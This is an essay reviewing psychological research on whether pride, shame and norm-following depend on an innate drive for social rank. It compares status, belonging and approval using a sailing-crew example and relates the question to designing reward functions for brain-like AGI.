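# Whether pride, shame and norm-following can exist without an innate status drive

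## What a status drive is and what doing without one would mean

Psychologists call pride, shame, guilt and embarrassment the self-conscious emotions because each involves evaluating oneself. People who feel them also follow norms, which are shared rules of conduct enforced by disapproval or punishment, and copy people they admire. Some theories trace all of this to a status drive, an inborn wish to rank above others for its own sake. Other theories trace it to the wish to be valued, to belong or to be right, none of which requires anyone else to rank lower.

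The dispute matters in practice for research on artificial intelligence. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn as the brain does. He treats the brain as a learning system with a built-in reward function, which makes dozens of things good or bad before any learning takes place, such as eating when hungry (good) and pain (bad). In a machine, a programmer would have to write that function. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) studies the human rewards behind pride and norm-following partly to find out whether they belong in it. If pride and norm-following don't depend on a status drive, the programmer can leave that drive out. If they do, a programmer who wants a norm-following machine must accept one that competes for rank, and an agent can raise its rank by pulling others down as well as by doing good work.

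### Status, belonging and approval

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. Deference means going along with someone's wishes or suggestions, and it is voluntary when it isn't given under threat. People defer voluntarily to those who seem able and willing to help them reach their goals. Because they only have to seem able, confident but incompetent people can have high status for a while. Status also varies with the setting, so the same woman may have high status at work and low status in her family.

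Status in this sense is also called prestige. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) distinguish it from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force. According to Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in humans*, people admire prestigious people and seek them out, but fear dominant people and avoid them. One person can have both prestige and dominance, since a respected leader with loyal followers can also punish people.

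Suppose a crew of five is on a long sailing trip. Ines navigates, and she has prestige because the others ask for her opinion and follow it, knowing she is usually right. Viktor uses dominance, getting his way by shouting and threatening to put people ashore. Sam cooks badly but tells good stories, and everyone wants him along next year, so he belongs as fully as anyone aboard. He still ranks low, since nobody asks him about the course and the others change the subject when he offers a view.

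We can't tell what Sam wants from his position in the crew. He may have a need to belong, meaning a wish for acceptance and lasting bonds, which the crew already satisfies. *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* (Leary and Gabriel, 2022) dates wide interest in this motive to a 1995 article by Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary. For decades before that, social psychologists had concentrated on motives inside the individual, such as the wish for consistency or self-esteem. Sam may also be approval-sensitive, meaning that he finds the others' good opinion rewarding and their bad opinion unpleasant, whatever they think of Ines. A groan at his stew would then hurt, even though his place in the crew is safe. A rank motive differs from both, because it would make Sam mind that the crew listens to Ines *rather than* to him.

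Status and liking depend on two different ways of being valuable. *The pursuit of status* (Leary, Jongman-Sereno and Diebels, 2014) bases status on instrumental social value, the resources or qualities that make someone useful for shared goals, and acceptance on relational value, how much people care about their relationship with someone. Sam has plenty of relational value and little instrumental value. *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2018) describes two experiments, with 104 and 259 participants, that used social feedback to vary people's status and acceptance independently. Higher status and higher acceptance each raised self-esteem, but only higher status raised narcissism, a grandiose view of oneself with a sense of entitlement. So people respond to each separately, although respect and liking tend to occur together outside the laboratory.

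### Inborn drives and learned wishes

An innate drive is a source of reward or displeasure that the genes build in. A learned desire develops during life, as the desire for money does. Status would be worth having even for someone with no innate desire for it. Anderson and colleagues list its benefits as friendly attention, privileges, influence over joint decisions and better access to scarce goods. They believe that the desire for status is fundamental, a case that depends on whether people want rank or only want to belong. But they also point out that, because every human group has status differences, these benefits alone would give people a strong reason to pursue status. This weakens the popular argument that the desire is innate because nearly everyone has it, since nearly everyone may have learned that status is useful.

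Status can bring acceptance. Agata Gasiorowska, Michael Folwarczny and Tobias Otterbring induced anxiety about close relationships in experimental participants. AlphaGalileo's *Fear of being abandoned can drive us to chase after social status* reports that the desire for expensive cars and homes then rose among those who also competed more with their own sex. This is consistent with some people chasing status because they fear being abandoned without it, though the effect's restriction to competitive participants suggests that this fear is not the only cause.

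A wish for status can also grow without any such calculation, when the pleasure of one reward spreads to things that resemble it or regularly come with it. Byrnes proposes an innate Approval Reward, which people feel when someone they like or admire feels good about them. A person with this reward will enjoy a compliment, and will soon enjoy the thought of being admired in general. Observers would call the result prestige-seeking. Byrnes used to posit a separate inborn drive to feel liked and admired, but dropped it after concluding that the broader Approval Reward would produce the same wish.

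A person or machine without a status drive has no inborn reward for standing higher than others, but may still come to seek status. A programmer can omit the drive by leaving rank out of a machine's reward function, yet the machine may still develop a desire for status. Preventing that desire is harder, because it requires controlling what the machine learns from all its other rewards.

### Three ways in which social emotions might need a status drive

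The claim that social emotions depend on status can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

The *content claim* is that pride and shame are about rank. On this view, pride is the feeling of rising in rank and shame is the feeling of falling, so a creature indifferent to rank could feel neither. Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm (2023), in *Pride*, come close to this in describing pride as the emotion that moves people "to do what it takes to get ahead and attain social status". But they are describing pride's function. An emotion can have evolved because it raised people's rank, even if rank isn't what people care about when they feel it. Sexual desire, for example, evolved because it led to children, but many people feel it when they don't want children.

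The strongest quantitative evidence for the content claim comes from Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2019), in *Pride and shame*. They had 2,751 people in 14 countries rate how much each of up to 240 acts and traits, from being an exceptional leader to being known as a thief, would raise or lower someone's "status and reputation" among peers. Other participants, all American, rated how much pride or shame they would feel if they had that reputation themselves. Averaged over participants, the pride ratings correlated with each country's status ratings at 0.82 to 0.94, and the shame ratings at −0.74 to −0.88. But the question combined status and reputation, and no one had to judge who would rank above whom. People who cared only about their reputation, and not at all about their rank, could have produced the same correlations.

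According to the *causal claim*, people learn norms and keep them because they care about rank, whatever the emotions themselves are about. Byrnes describes a school of thought in which prestige is always the goal and everything else is a means to it. When a man brings his friend Zoe good news, on the prestige account he looks forward to Zoe admiring him a little more. On Byrnes's account he looks forward to Zoe being happy when he tells her, and the extra admiration is incidental. Byrnes considers this a minor dispute because both accounts predict more or less the same behaviour. That may be right for ordinary people, but the difference matters to someone who proposes to build an agent with only one of the two motives.

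The causal claim also has rivals that don't involve prestige. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* discusses the idea that the motivation to follow norms is psychologically primitive, part of a package of mechanisms for learning local rules, complying with them and punishing those who break them. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes that people inherit mechanisms specialised for rules and gives culture a much larger role. The causal claim is false if the motivation is primitive, but it remains open if culture builds the motivation, because something must still make people care about the approval and punishment through which a culture teaches.

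The *mechanism claim* is that one brain circuit produces both the social emotions and the pursuit of status. Byrnes holds a version of it. He places the circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, though the neuron groups he proposes are still hypothetical. His theory, the most developed of its kind, is that one reward produces pride, norm-following and status-seeking. If he is right, pride does not require an innate desire for rank, but the programmer has no separate status drive to leave out, so a desire for admiration would tend to appear wherever pride and norm-following did.

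A person who takes pride in something that doesn't affect their rank is a counterexample to the content claim but not to the mechanism claim. Evidence against the mechanism claim would need to show that a drug, an injury or a personality trait reduces rank-seeking but leaves pride and norm-following unchanged. Psychologists call such a result a dissociation.

### The argument from being valued

The simplest argument for the content claim is short enough to set out in full.

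1. Pride is pleasure at being valued by other people.
2. To be valued more is to have higher status.
3. So pride is pleasure at having higher status.

The first premise has good evidence behind it. Sznycer et al. (2017) ran tests in 16 nations and found that the pride people feel over an act or trait closely tracks how favourably others in the same place judge it. The value that other people place on someone for an act or trait is called audience valuation, and a loss of it is called devaluation. A minor objection is that pride could track audience valuation without being about it. Tracy and colleagues hold that people feel self-conscious emotions when they live up to, or fall short of, their own picture of who they are or ought to be, which need not match what others think. The rest of this section assumes that the premise is true.

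The second premise is the problem, because "more" can mean more than before or more than other people. A *level* is an amount of regard, while a *rank* is a position relative to others, and either can go up while the other stays the same or goes down. Suppose the crew's regard for its members as sailors, out of ten, is 8 for Ines, 6 for the newcomer Jon and 4 for Sam. If a good week raises each figure by one, Sam's level rises to 5 but he still ranks third. If a bad week instead lowers the figures to 2 for Ines, 1 for Jon and 3 for Sam, his level falls but he now ranks first.

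The same distinction applies to rewards. An absolute social reward grows with *v*, the regard that Sam receives, while a relative social reward grows with *v* − *m*, where *m* is the average regard that the others receive. Adding one point to everybody's regard increases the absolute reward and leaves the relative reward unchanged.

Definitions of status differ on this point, which helps the argument go unnoticed. Henderson, in *What is social status*, quotes the economist Chaim Fershtman, who defines status as a ranking of individuals or groups, and the philosopher Agnes Callard, who defines it as "How much value other people accord you." Under Callard's definition the second premise is trivially true, but the conclusion says only that people enjoy others' regard, not that they wish to stand above anyone. The conclusion would tell us something substantial about rank if status meant what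 Fershtman says, but then the second premise is false, as Sam's good week shows. Anderson and colleagues combine the two senses. Respect and admiration can rise for a whole group at once, whereas they describe deference as placing another person above oneself. They also remark that two equally rich people will not grant each other higher status for their money.

The same premise has a second gap. Even if Sam's friends come to value him more than they value Ines, they may value him as company and still ask Ines about the course. Durkee and colleagues call human status a special case of social value, and hold that having qualities others value is necessary for lasting status but not sufficient.

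A defender of the argument could fairly reply that the level and the rank are hard to separate in real life, which is why surveys so rarely tell the two rewards apart. Regard is often scarce. Durkee and colleagues note that people have room for only a few close friends, so one person's gain there tends to be another's loss. People also need some idea of what others get to know whether a 5 is good. But the conclusion still doesn't follow, because someone who competes for a scarce friendship may want only the friendship, and someone who looks at other people's marks may only want to know how well they themselves did.

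### Three test cases

Level and rank usually move together, so the most informative situations are those where they can't. Three such situations, all easy to imagine aboard the boat, distinguish between the motives better than most questionnaires do.

Equal praise can help distinguish a desire for approval from a desire for rank. Suppose all five members of a crew receive the same warm praise after a hard crossing. Everyone is held in higher regard, but their order within the crew has not changed. A sailor who wants approval is pleased, while one who cares only about rank has gained nothing and may even feel let down on hearing that the others got the same praise. The test works only if the sailors compare themselves with each other, because if other boats are watching, the whole crew may have risen in rank together. A sailor with both motives should still enjoy the praise, but less than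 if no one else had received it.

Jon, alone on the night watch, finds a badly frayed rope and spends an hour replacing it. Nobody will ever know. If he feels proud, his pride did not require an actual gain in status or acceptance. Mahadevan and colleagues use the example of Robinson Crusoe, who could gain neither on his island. But Byrnes argues that imagining the approval of friends or heroes gives a faint version of the reward, and that people can still feel bound by a rule in private because the situation resembles earlier ones in which somebody found out. Knowing that nobody will find out does not immediately remove the feeling, just as knowing that a spider is sealed in a box does not calm someone sitting on the box. Private pride is therefore evidence against theories that require real observers, but it does not rule out an imagined audience. To tell whether Jon's pride depends on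 an imagined audience or on a standard he holds as his own, we would need to know what he would feel if the people he admires thought the repair was a waste of time.

Olga, the oldest aboard, once sailed around the world. The others admire her and toast her at dinner, then set the course without asking her. She has respect and admiration but no deference, so by Anderson and colleagues' definition she lacks part of status. Such people are uncommon. In one study that Anderson and colleagues cite, peers' ratings of respect and of status correlated at about 0.84, so researchers often use one as a proxy for the other. If Olga wants only esteem, she should be content. Byrnes, in *Social status part 2/2*, likewise distinguishes the innate drives he suspects people have, such as a drive to feel feared, from the ability to lead that those drives tend to bring. If Olga is unhappy, a rank motive could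 explain it, but she may also simply think the course is wrong and want to get home safely. Offering her a vote equal to everyone else's would be more informative, because it would satisfy a wish to be heard but not a wish to rank above the others.

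## Whether people want rank or only want to belong

Anderson and colleagues argue that the desire for status is a fundamental motive and that people don't seek status only because it brings acceptance. If they did, there would be no separate wish for rank to explain. By their criteria, a fundamental motive affects long-term health and well-being as well as mood, drives many kinds of behaviour, and operates across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. It must also be non-derivative, meaning that people want its object as an end in itself. A child's wish for ice cream fails this test because it derives from hunger.

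They draw nine hypotheses from these criteria. People with higher status should be happier, have higher self-esteem and get ill less often. People in general should monitor status closely, work to gain it, prefer groups that grant it to them and react strongly when they might lose it. These effects should remain after researchers allow for how well liked people are, and they should hold for all kinds of people. The review finds support for all nine, though it describes the cross-cultural research as scant.

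### The evidence that people want status

Some of the best evidence on well-being comes from Anderson's own earlier studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods. Status in these groups predicted well-being with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45, so people one standard deviation higher in status tended to be nearly half a standard deviation higher in well-being. Self-reported status still predicted well-being after the researchers controlled for how accepted people felt. When business students graduated and joined new workplaces, their well-being rose and fell with their status.

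People also go to some trouble over status. Carolyn and Muzafer Sherif described a company whose vice presidents all started with identical offices and one-pen desk sets. When one of them moved up to a two-pen set, they all worked their way up to three within four days. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between having more of something than others and having more of it in absolute terms. People preferred to be more attractive than others, even if it made them less attractive in absolute terms. They also cared a lot about relative position in intelligence and in praise from a supervisor, and least about vacation time. The result for praise comes close to showing that people want to be valued more than others. But people who don't care about rank might also prefer to get more praise than their colleagues, because promotions are limited and praise that everyone gets doesn't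 tell anyone how well they are doing.

Anderson and colleagues argue that status isn't just a means to belonging, and they cite studies that measured both. Marc Fournier, for example, found that adolescents whose classmates rated them higher in status had higher self-esteem and less depression, even after he controlled for how much those classmates liked spending time with them. The review also describes people who risk being liked less to gain respect, by boasting about their abilities or by avoiding asking for help, even though asking for a favour can make a person better liked.

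### Respect is not the same as rank

These results suggest that people want something besides being liked, but whether that is rank depends on what the studies measured. The review uses respect as a proxy for status. In the largest study it covers, Louis Tay and Ed Diener surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that respect predicted people's long-term feelings better than any other need they examined. They measured respect by asking people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something. Everyone in a village could answer yes to both questions, so the measure doesn't separate being respected from ranking above others. Since one of the questions is about pride, the study also can't show what pride depends on.

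Correlations within a single group can't separate respect from rank, for a purely arithmetical reason. Let *v* again be one member's regard and *m* the others' average. In a group of *n* people who receive a total regard of *T*, *m* = (*T* − *v*)/(*n* − 1), and therefore

*v* − *m* = (*nv* − *T*)/(*n* − 1).

Because *n* and *T* are the same for every member, *v* − *m* is a straight-line function of *v*. Happiness will therefore correlate exactly as strongly with relative regard as with absolute regard, whichever people care about. If Ines, Jon and Sam were the only people aboard, with 8, 6 and 4 points of regard, their relative scores would be 3, 0 and −3, and no correlation among the three could show which scores mattered to them. Researchers could find out only by comparing groups with different totals or by changing everyone's regard at once.

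Studies of income and employment do compare groups. In England, people who earned more than their neighbours were more satisfied with their lives, and unemployment did more harm when the people around them had jobs. This is better evidence that people care about relative position. But the only unemployed person on a street may also suffer from the neighbours' disapproval, which could be milder if half of them were out of work too.

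The review leaves out dominance, on the grounds that few scholars think people have a fundamental need to influence others through fear. This removes some of the most informative cases. Viktor gets control by shouting but loses the crew's good opinion, which someone who wanted only to be valued would not accept. People with prestige rise in rank by being valued, so it is much harder to tell whether they want the rank or only want to be valued. The review also doesn't exclude dominance completely. It cites killings in Detroit that grew out of trivial quarrels, such as who could use a pool table, as evidence that people react strongly to threats to their status. A man in such a quarrel may want others to fear him at least as much as he wants their respect.

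So the review makes a good case that people want respect as well as affection, but a much weaker case that they want other people to be respected less.

### The case for belonging

In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) proposed that people have an innate drive to form and keep a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. To satisfy this drive, people need frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, within lasting relationships in which they care about each other's welfare. Chatting with friendly strangers isn't enough. The theory predicts that a new friend can in time replace a lost one, and that people who have enough relationships will put less effort into finding more. Baumeister and Leary also suggest that the need for power may come from the need to belong, and Leary later extended this argument to status.

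Several well-known lists of basic motives omit status. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's, for example, consists of autonomy, competence and relatedness. Income and other marks of success also predict well-being only weakly, which is a reason to doubt that status is important. Jean Twenge and Keith Campbell combined 446 samples and found a correlation of 0.08 between socioeconomic status and self-esteem. Anderson and colleagues reply that people compare themselves with neighbours and coworkers, so a person's income relative to the whole country is a poor guide to how much respect they get. This is a fair answer to the statistics, and the lists only show what the theorists who wrote them believed.

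Leary distinguishes relational value, as when friends value us for our company, from instrumental value, as when colleagues value us for our usefulness. This distinction does not separate the desire to belong from the desire for rank, because some groups accept people only if they are useful. Leary and Gabriel discuss five kinds of social tie, to communities, working coalitions, mates, kin and friends, and note that each has its own criteria for acceptance. Coalitions want members who can contribute to their goals. A racing crew may drop a bad sailor even if they enjoy his company, so a sailor who only wants to belong to the crew has a reason to boast about his skill. This weakens the argument from self-promotion, because people who boast may be giving up affection for the sake of membership rather than rank.

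The need to belong should weaken once people have enough relationships, but the desire for status seems to grow as people gain it, which could help to distinguish the two motives. Robb Willer told some participants in a group game that the others found them highly prestigious and honourable. These participants gave more to the group in the next round, while those told that they had only moderate prestige gave less. If success does strengthen the desire for status, it is hard to see how that desire could be merely a form of the need to belong. However, the participants with high prestige ratings may have been protecting their status, since other experiments in the review found that people will pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it.

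### Self-esteem as a gauge

According to sociometer theory, self-esteem tracks social acceptance. When others seem likely to reject us, our self-esteem falls, which feels unpleasant and prompts us to repair the relationship, much as hunger prompts us to eat. In a later version of the theory, self-esteem tracks relational value in general, or how much others value their relationships with us. This leaves open whether being respected also raises self-esteem.

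In *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues (2016) proposed hierometer theory, in which self-esteem tracks status and regulates how assertively a person competes. They compare social life to poker, where players raise on a good hand and fold on a bad one. Contests for status are risky, so people with low status should usually give way. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021) argue that submission may be the better strategy for someone who lacks the resources or allies to win. If they are right, a meek person may want status as much as anyone but expect to lose.

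The 2016 paper tested both theories with online questionnaires. Participants rated, for example, how important others considered them and how much others liked them, then completed scales of self-esteem, narcissism, assertiveness and friendliness. Mahadevan and colleagues repeated the comparison in two further samples for their 2018 paper. The table shows how strongly self-esteem and narcissism each correlated with status after controlling for inclusion (being liked and accepted), and with inclusion after controlling for status. The 2016 figures also control for the overlap between self-esteem and narcissism.

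| Sample | Status and self-esteem | Inclusion and self-esteem | Status and narcissism | Inclusion and narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 626 adults (2016) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| 680 adults (2016) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| 940 adults (2018) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 627 adults (2018) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The correlations in the first sample make it hard to reduce status to acceptance. Status correlated with inclusion at 0.64, and inclusion correlated with self-esteem at 0.55. If status affected self-esteem only by increasing inclusion, status and self-esteem should correlate at about 0.64 × 0.55, or 0.35. They correlated at 0.63 before any controls. The main weakness is that participants rated their own status, and people who think well of themselves may assume that others do too.

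The results for behaviour favoured hierometer theory. People with higher self-esteem were more assertive, as the theory predicts. Sociometer theory, at least as the 2016 paper interprets it, implies that people with low self-esteem should be friendlier to win back acceptance, but in both samples they were less friendly.

The two experiments in the 2018 paper avoid the problem of self-rated status. Students took a fake test of "social value", and a computer told them how much status and inclusion they could expect in life, compared with a national sample of young adults. It set each result independently, at about either the 90th or the 35th percentile. In both experiments, status raised self-esteem more than inclusion did. In the first, status accounted for about 10% of the variation in self-esteem and inclusion for 4%, in each case excluding variation explained by the other factors. In the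 second, the figures were 26% and 14%.

The second experiment also suggests that expecting respect raises self-esteem more in people who also expect to be liked. On a scale from 1 to 8, average self-esteem was 6.87 among students who expected to be both respected and liked, 4.94 among those who expected only to be respected, 4.37 among those who expected only to be liked, and 3.94 among those who expected neither. Expecting respect therefore added 2.5 points for students who expected to be liked but only 1 point for those who didn't. The first experiment did not find this interaction, though it was smaller and used a different measure of self-esteem.

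Students evidently care about respect apart from affection. But the experiments don't show that they care about rank, because all the feedback came as percentiles. A student at the 91st percentile for inclusion learned that she would be liked more than most of her peers, so the experiments varied relative liking as well as relative respect. A better test would tell some students that people will respect them highly and will respect everyone else in the sample just as much.

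Mahadevan has since asked 415 people to keep a diary for ten days. They reported higher self-esteem on days when they rated both their status and their inclusion higher. This makes it less likely that the earlier correlations merely reflect stable differences between confident and unconfident people, though a bad mood could still lower all three ratings on the same day.

### Societies that put down would-be superiors

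Egalitarian foragers look like an exception to any universal desire for status. Christopher Boehm's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) surveys accounts of small societies whose members deliberately stop anyone from ruling them. They mock a boastful or bossy man, ignore his orders or move away from him, and in extreme cases they kill him. Richard Lee describes a gentler method in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969). He bought an enormous ox for a group of !Kung foragers, who told him it was a bag of bones. They also belittle their own hunters' large kills, so that no hunter starts to think of himself as a chief.

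Boehm thinks forager groups have to keep policing would-be rulers because people keep trying to dominate one another, so he does not conclude that foragers lack a desire for rank. This is plausible, but groups would need to do this even if only some people tried to dominate others. Groups also mainly police bossing and boasting, which leaves people free to admire a good hunter quietly.

Christopher von Rueden argues that differences in prestige persist even in societies without formal leaders. Anderson and colleagues cite his work for the claim that men in small-scale societies gain status through skill in hunting or medicine. They also cite his finding that, among the Tsimane' of the Amazon, men who earn more spend a larger share of their income on visible goods such as watches and radios. But the Tsimane' grow crops and sell some of them, so their behavior isn't clear evidence of what foragers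 want.

Von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi made a more direct comparison in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (2016). Higher-status men had somewhat greater reproductive success, with an average correlation of 0.19, and the effect was not significantly different among foragers. So natural selection could have favoured status-seeking even in egalitarian groups. But the measures of status included strength and hunting ability, which might help a man raise children whether or not he cares what others think of him. Differences in prestige also don't show that everyone wants prestige, since a group can defer to a tracker who doesn't want the attention.

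Egalitarian groups are especially relevant to the claim that people follow norms because they care about rank, since their norms forbid people to seek rank openly. A hunter who belittles his own kill may care more about avoiding disapproval than about gaining rank. Or he may have learned that modesty wins respect in his group, in which case he is still pursuing status. A hunter with this second motive should start to boast if he moved to a town and learned that boasting won respect there.

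### Separate motives need not be innate

The desire for status could be separate from the need to belong and still be learned. The desire for money, for example, is separate from hunger, but people learn it. Anderson and colleagues call a motive non-derivative if people now want its object for its own sake. People could have first wanted status for its benefits and only later for itself. To show that the desire is innate, researchers would need other evidence, for instance that it appears before children could have learned that status brings benefits. They would also have to explain why people high in the trait of honesty-humility care so little about status, and how genes could specify such an abstract goal.

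Failing to separate the two motives would not settle the matter either. Surveys could fail to distinguish two innate drives if the same events usually satisfied both. A single innate reward could also produce both desires, as the mechanism claim suggests.

The evidence that the desire for status isn't derived from another motive is also narrower than it sounds, because Anderson and colleagues concentrate on one possible source, the need to belong. Someone can want to be thought competent without wanting a closer relationship with the people who think so, and without minding if they think everyone else is just as competent. If the desire for respect grew out of this kind of sensitivity to approval, tests that control only for liking and acceptance would not reveal it.

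## Pride in meeting a standard, in being valued and in outranking others

Jon could be proud of the rope he replaced on the night watch because he met a standard by fitting it properly. He could also be proud of deserving the crew's esteem, since they would think well of him if they knew, or of being a better sailor than Viktor, who would have made a mess of it. Only the last of these reasons requires someone else to do worse. If people can be proud without thinking that they outdid someone, pride isn't always about rank.

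Equal praise and unseen work affect these kinds of pride differently.

| What the person is proud of | Everyone gets the same praise | Nobody will ever know |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a standard | No change, unless the praise carries news about the work | No change |
| Others' esteem | More pride | No pride, unless the person imagines or expects an audience |
| Superiority over others | No extra pride | Pride can survive, because people can compare themselves with others in private |

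Someone who feels proud in private may still care about being better than others. Jon can gloat over Viktor while alone on watch, although he can't gain status there. To find out whether he cares about being better, we could tell him that everyone aboard would have fitted the rope just as well, and see whether he is still proud.

Meeting a standard, being valued and outranking others often happen together. A crew that sets out to win a race can meet its standard only by beating the other boats, and people admire winners. Tracy and colleagues describe judo competitors from 30 nations who expanded their posture and tilted back their heads after winning Olympic matches. Athletes blind from birth did the same at the Paralympic Games, and they can't have learned the display by watching anyone. This is good evidence that the display is innate. But each winner had met a standard, earned admiration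 and beaten an opponent at once, so the display doesn't show which of these the winners were proud of.

### Authentic and hubristic pride

The best-known classification of pride, by the psychologists Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins, distinguishes *authentic pride*, a feeling of accomplishment and confidence, from *hubristic pride*, a feeling of arrogance and conceit. In both, people credit themselves with something good. A lottery winner may be overjoyed, but she won't be proud unless she credits herself with picking the number.

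Tracy and Robins originally explained the difference between authentic and hubristic pride by how people account for their success. Someone who thinks she won because she practised should feel authentic pride, while someone who thinks she won because she is great should feel hubristic pride. They measure each facet by asking people to rate seven items. The authentic items are feeling accomplished, successful, confident, fulfilled and productive, feeling that one is achieving, and having self-worth. The hubristic items are feeling arrogant, conceited, egotistical, pompous, smug, snobbish and stuck-up. None of the authentic items mentions other people. The hubristic items come much closer to pride in superiority, because snobbish people look down on others.

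Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2010), in *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status*, suggested that the two facets evolved to help people gain different kinds of rank. Feeling superior would prepare someone to intimidate others and so gain dominance. Feeling accomplished would reward the effort and skill that earn prestige. To test this, they asked 191 undergraduates to rate their own pride, dominance and prestige. They also asked 91 male athletes from four university teams to rate their own pride and had teammates rate each athlete's dominance and prestige.

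| Group and facet | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Students, hubristic pride | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Students, authentic pride | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Athletes, hubristic pride | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Athletes, authentic pride | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The students' figures are correlations and the athletes' are regression coefficients, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the pattern is the same. The athletes' results are more convincing because a boastful student might exaggerate both his pride and his rank. They show that teammates tend to respect people who often feel accomplished, but not that these people want to rank above their teammates. An athlete who trains hard and plays well has good reason to feel accomplished, and his teammates have good reason to respect him, even if he never thinks about his rank in the team. Cheng and colleagues accept that prestige may lead to pride as well as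 the reverse.

In *Pride and Social Status*, Bolló, Bőthe and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in four Hungarian studies. People who felt respected and admired in their own social groups reported more prestige, and people with more prestige reported more authentic pride. Income and education had no consistent relationship with either facet of pride. In the first study, of 552 participants, the prestige items asked whether others sought the participant's advice and considered them an expert. The dominance items asked whether participants enjoyed control and authority over others. So hubristic pride went with a wish for power, whereas authentic pride went with being consulted, which could happen to someone who hadn't sought it.

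### Whether the hubristic scale measures pride

These results make hubristic pride central to the case for a rank-based form of pride, but psychologists disagree about whether the hubristic scale measures pride at all.

The explanation based on effort and ability was challenged first. In *Conceptual and empirical challenges to the "authentic" versus "hubristic" model of pride*, Holbrook, Piazza and Fessler (2014) found that people with high authentic scores credited their successes to both effort and ability. Hubristic scores were unrelated to crediting success to either, but people with high hubristic scores tended to blame their failures on their own shortcomings, which one would not expect of arrogant people.

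Leah Dickens and Brett Murphy made the broader criticism in 2023 that people readily call others snobbish or pompous but rarely apply these words to themselves. Someone who calls herself pompous may be reporting that others think she is, and she may be ashamed of it. Dickens and Murphy could also point to a meta-analysis by Dickens and Robins in which hubristic pride scores correlated with negative emotion, although pride is supposed to be pleasant.

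Tracy, Mercadante and Robins (2023), in *The Viability and Validity of the Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales*, replied that the words on the scale came from ordinary people's own descriptions of pride. They considered most of the criticisms wrong or exaggerated, and the rest not serious enough to invalidate the scale, though they agreed that psychologists could improve it. They conceded that some respondents might be reporting other people's opinions of them, but said nobody had evidence of this.

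Dickens, Murphy and Duong (2026), in *How do laypersons interpret the Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales?*, sought that evidence in three studies with 509 native English speakers in total. In the first, 147 people read each scale and wrote down what they thought it measured. Only three mentioned pride for the authentic scale and two for the hubristic one. This seems to count against both scales, though the instructions had called them personality measures, which may have discouraged people from naming an emotion. The other answers are more useful. For the authentic scale, 84% gave a positive description, such as self-esteem or success, while 56% gave a negative one for the hubristic scale, such as selfishness or narcissism.

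In the second study, 154 people imagined strongly feeling what each item described, then named the emotion they would be having. For the authentic items, they named happiness 450 times and pride 130 times. For the hubristic items, they named sadness most often (90 times), followed by pride (87) and anger (76). Shame came fifth, with 37. A person feeling shame could therefore get the same score on the hubristic scale as a person feeling pride.

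The third study asked people to recall a time when they had felt "successful, accomplished, and confident", and another when they had felt "pompous, conceited, and arrogant". About 93% could recall feeling successful, but only 35% could recall feeling pompous. Of those who recalled feeling pompous, about 70% said they had also felt proud of their hard work, their talents or both. This lends some support to Tracy and Robins, since arrogance and pride evidently do occur together. But only about half of the people who recalled feeling pompous described a success, and 40% had felt bad, sad or upset, compared with 2% of those who recalled feeling successful.

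Dickens and colleagues admit that they began with a low opinion of the hubristic scale, and they did not preregister their analyses. Even so, the range of answers makes it hard to defend the scale as a measure of one emotion. The researchers don't reject the idea of hubristic pride itself, and they recommend testing it again with better measures.

The claim that pride comes in two forms still has some support. People sort words for pride into an admirable group and an obnoxious one, and Tracy and colleagues report the same division among Chinese students who supplied their own words in Chinese. But two groups of words needn't describe two emotions. Observers can't distinguish the two forms by posture and expression alone, and the proposed difference in how people explain success has not held up well. There may be a single emotion that people call hubristic when someone boasts or claims too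 much credit. Holbrook and colleagues propose a similar model, in which "hubristic" refers to displays of pride that go beyond what the person's success merits.

The dispute matters less for the authentic scale, which both sides accept as a measure of pride, although it may also measure self-esteem and general good feeling. The athletes' authentic pride was unrelated to dominance, so people can evidently feel proud without trying to frighten anyone. Their scores on the hubristic scale predicted how domineering their teammates found them. But if those scores don't measure pride, this result shows only that men who call themselves arrogant tend to intimidate people, and it is not evidence for an emotion of pride in superiority.

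### Pride as a forecast of what others will value

In *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017) explain pride without dividing it into two kinds. They argue that our ancestors depended on others for food and protection, especially when ill or injured, and so benefited from being people others wanted to help. In their theory, pride evolved to guide people towards acts and traits that others would value.

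Suppose Ines is thinking of learning to forecast storms. The skill would be useful to her and would make the crew value her more. On this theory, the pride she feels when she imagines having the skill is an estimate of how much more they would value her. She adds this to the direct benefit and weighs both against the time and effort of learning. Once she has the skill, pride prompts her to let the others know and to expect better treatment from them.

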